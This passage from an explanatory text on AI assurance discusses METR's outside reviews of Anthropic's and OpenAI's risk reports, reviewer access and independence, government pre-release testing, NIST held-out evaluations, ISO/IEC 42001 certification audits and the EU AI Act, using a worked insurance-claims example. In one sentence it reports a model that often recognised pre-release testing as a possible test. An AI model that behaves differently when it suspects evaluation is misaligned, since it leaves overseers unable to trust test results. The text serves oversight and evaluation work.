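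METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, but much of Anthropic's argument contributed little to METR's, so reporting only that they agreed would be misleading. The difference will matter when a more capable model arrives, because a conclusion that depends on limited capability will then need new evidence, whereas good evidence of alignment or of effective safeguards might have carried over in part. METR's finding is also a judgement by three people about a written report. It doesn't prove that any model is misaligned, or that Anthropic's unpublished evidence is as weak as the report made it appear.

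METR had already raised a similar objection in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### Who reviews, and how much they may see

NIST's MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A colleague with the right expertise from another department can therefore fill this role, and the insurer already has one, who keeps the evaluation set away from the engineers. Organisations should also consult users, specialists and affected communities as far as their tolerance for risk requires.

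That colleague can prevent cheating but may share the company's assumptions. Suppose the insurer hires a retired claims manager from another firm to reread the test claims labelled ordinary, and she considers 20 of them urgent. The assistant had also marked all 20 as ordinary. If the insurer accepts her view, the share of urgent claims the assistant found falls from 97% to 92.4% (388 of 420). The margin of error would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in the labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against such blind spots as one reason to invite outsiders.

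The independence of an outside review depends on who pays the reviewers, who chooses the questions and who can stop publication. Reviews also differ in how much access the company gives. Reviewers may only be able to send prompts to the finished product and read its answers, or they may also get the model's private reasoning and a version without safeguards. With the deepest access, they can examine the model's internal workings and the company's records. More access usually makes for a better assessment, but it also exposes more of the company's secrets, which gives the company more reason to control what the reviewers publish.

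METR (2026) got good access to GPT-5.6 Sol that June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding harness. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication.

METR later had much more access at Anthropic, which shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed.

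Deeper access in the wider study behind that review gave METR's reviewers a better basis for their judgement than in October, but the public had to take more of that judgement on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

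Companies have begun to let outside reviewers work inside their offices. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. Its protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These rules are important because reviewers who spend months in a company's office may come to share its views or hope for a job there.

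Reviews can also take place without a launch, since a review tied to each public release would miss models that a company only uses internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual products, including the most capable models they were using internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly.

### Government tests and unseen data

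Government evaluators have no product to sell, and they may have security expertise that private firms lack. In August 2024, the American institute that later became NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, AISI, has also tested models before release, including the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that often identified its situation as a possible test.

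Such agreements are voluntary, so evaluators who find an alarming result can tell the company but have no power under the agreement to stop the launch. The fact that a government institute tested a model is therefore no more informative to a buyer than "testing complete" among the insurer's release criteria, and the buyer should ask what the institute found and what the company changed.

OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities. It supports state legislation until Congress acts, including California's SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Developers' support for outside assessment is welcome, but they also have an interest in how the law defines an acceptable assessor.

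NIST can also act as a neutral examiner, as it does in its long-running tests of face recognition. Developers hand over their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers never receive. NIST tests every product on the same images, and developers can't train on them or choose which result to publish. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, from July 2026, likewise uses data that the developers haven't seen.

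This method deals well with contamination, but it is harder to apply to a large language model that runs only on its maker's servers, because testers have to send the questions to those servers. A neutral score would help the insurer choose a model but couldn't replace a test on the insurer's own claims.

### What a certification auditor examines

A certification auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, usually under the supervision of a national accreditation body.

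The audit normally has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the main documents, such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. Shorter surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and the organisation needs a full recertification audit every three years.

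At the insurer, an auditor might pick R1 and follow it through the evidence file, checking when the managers set the 95% target, when the engineers ran the test, who approved the plan, where the run record is and what the manager decided. The auditor would find that the system failed the requirement, and that the insurer recorded the failure correctly and did not release the system. This counts in the insurer's favour because its controls worked.

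If the manager had released the assistant without testing R3, the auditor could report a nonconformity, because the insurer would have broken its own deployment plan. The insurer would then have to find the cause and correct it. But the auditor wouldn't normally relabel the 400 claims or rerun the assistant. Nor could the auditor fail the insurer merely for choosing an 80% target, if the insurer had assessed the risk and justified the figure.

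ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which covers matters such as impartiality. For example, a body that has advised the insurer on its management system should wait at least two years before certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, mainly on what audit teams need to know and how much time they should allow for an audit. An auditor who knows only information security might accept a test report that doesn't mention contamination. The new requirements should make that less likely, but the audit still doesn't test the model itself.

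Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified organisation may not put the certification mark on a product or a laboratory test report, or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms. The insurer could therefore mention its certificate on its website, but not print the mark on the report of the assistant's 97% result.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report 21 months later doesn't contradict the certificate, because a company can have the policies, responsible staff and regular reviews that the standard requires and still produce an argument that outside experts find too weak. Buyers should also be careful with looser references to the standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach to risk.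 This describes an influence on the company's methods, not an auditor's finding.

A buyer can learn more from a supplier's certificate by asking for its scope and the statement of applicability. The certificate may cover only one subsidiary or product line, and the supplier may have excluded a control the buyer cares about.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of management audits object that an organisation can learn to satisfy the auditor without improving its product. Auditors can check whether records are well kept more easily than whether tests are good. Staff may start writing records for the auditor, and a company with a mediocre system and excellent documents will have an easier audit than one with a better system and worse documents.

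An audit that relies on a company's own records can fail if the company falsifies them. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors of TÜV Rheinland, the German company that certified its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the certifier had no general duty to examine the devices, inspect business records or make unannounced visits, but that it did have to act if evidence suggested that the implants might not meet the requirements.

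Defenders of audits can reply that forgetting a test is much more common than fraud. Suppose the insurer's supplier updates the model in a busy month and nobody repeats the test for R2. Without an audit, the omission might go unnoticed until a customer received someone else's address. An audit makes each result traceable to a test, a version and a decision. It also makes the department repeat tests it would otherwise be tempted to skip, because the department knows that an outside auditor will ask for the record within a year.

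I think both points are consistent with the insurer using the audit to check whether it has forgotten anything, and it should find someone else to check its measurements.

Defenders of certification have less evidence that it produces better AI systems. The standard dates only from December 2023, and showing such an effect would require comparing similar systems from certified and uncertified organisations on the same tests.

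### The European quality-management standard

Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. Its written procedures must include procedures for examining, testing and validating the AI system before, during and after development. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard for these quality management systems, prEN 18286.

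ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft share methods such as assigning responsibilities, controlling documents and correcting faults, but they differ in what they protect. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI according to its own objectives and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the AI Act, a provider has to meet legal requirements for each high-risk system that are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it can't excuse a breach by showing that its management had accepted the risk.

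If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's *Official Journal* as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though authorities can still challenge the provider. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard doesn't create this presumption by itself, so a certificate under it can't substitute for compliance with Article 17.

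The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, and the insurer doesn't need the European standard for now. That would change if the insurer built a system to price life or health cover, though the Act would generally let it carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Its quality system would then have more legal force than it has under a voluntary certificate, but might receive less outside scrutiny. The insurer would still need tests to show that the pricing system was accurate enough for its purpose.
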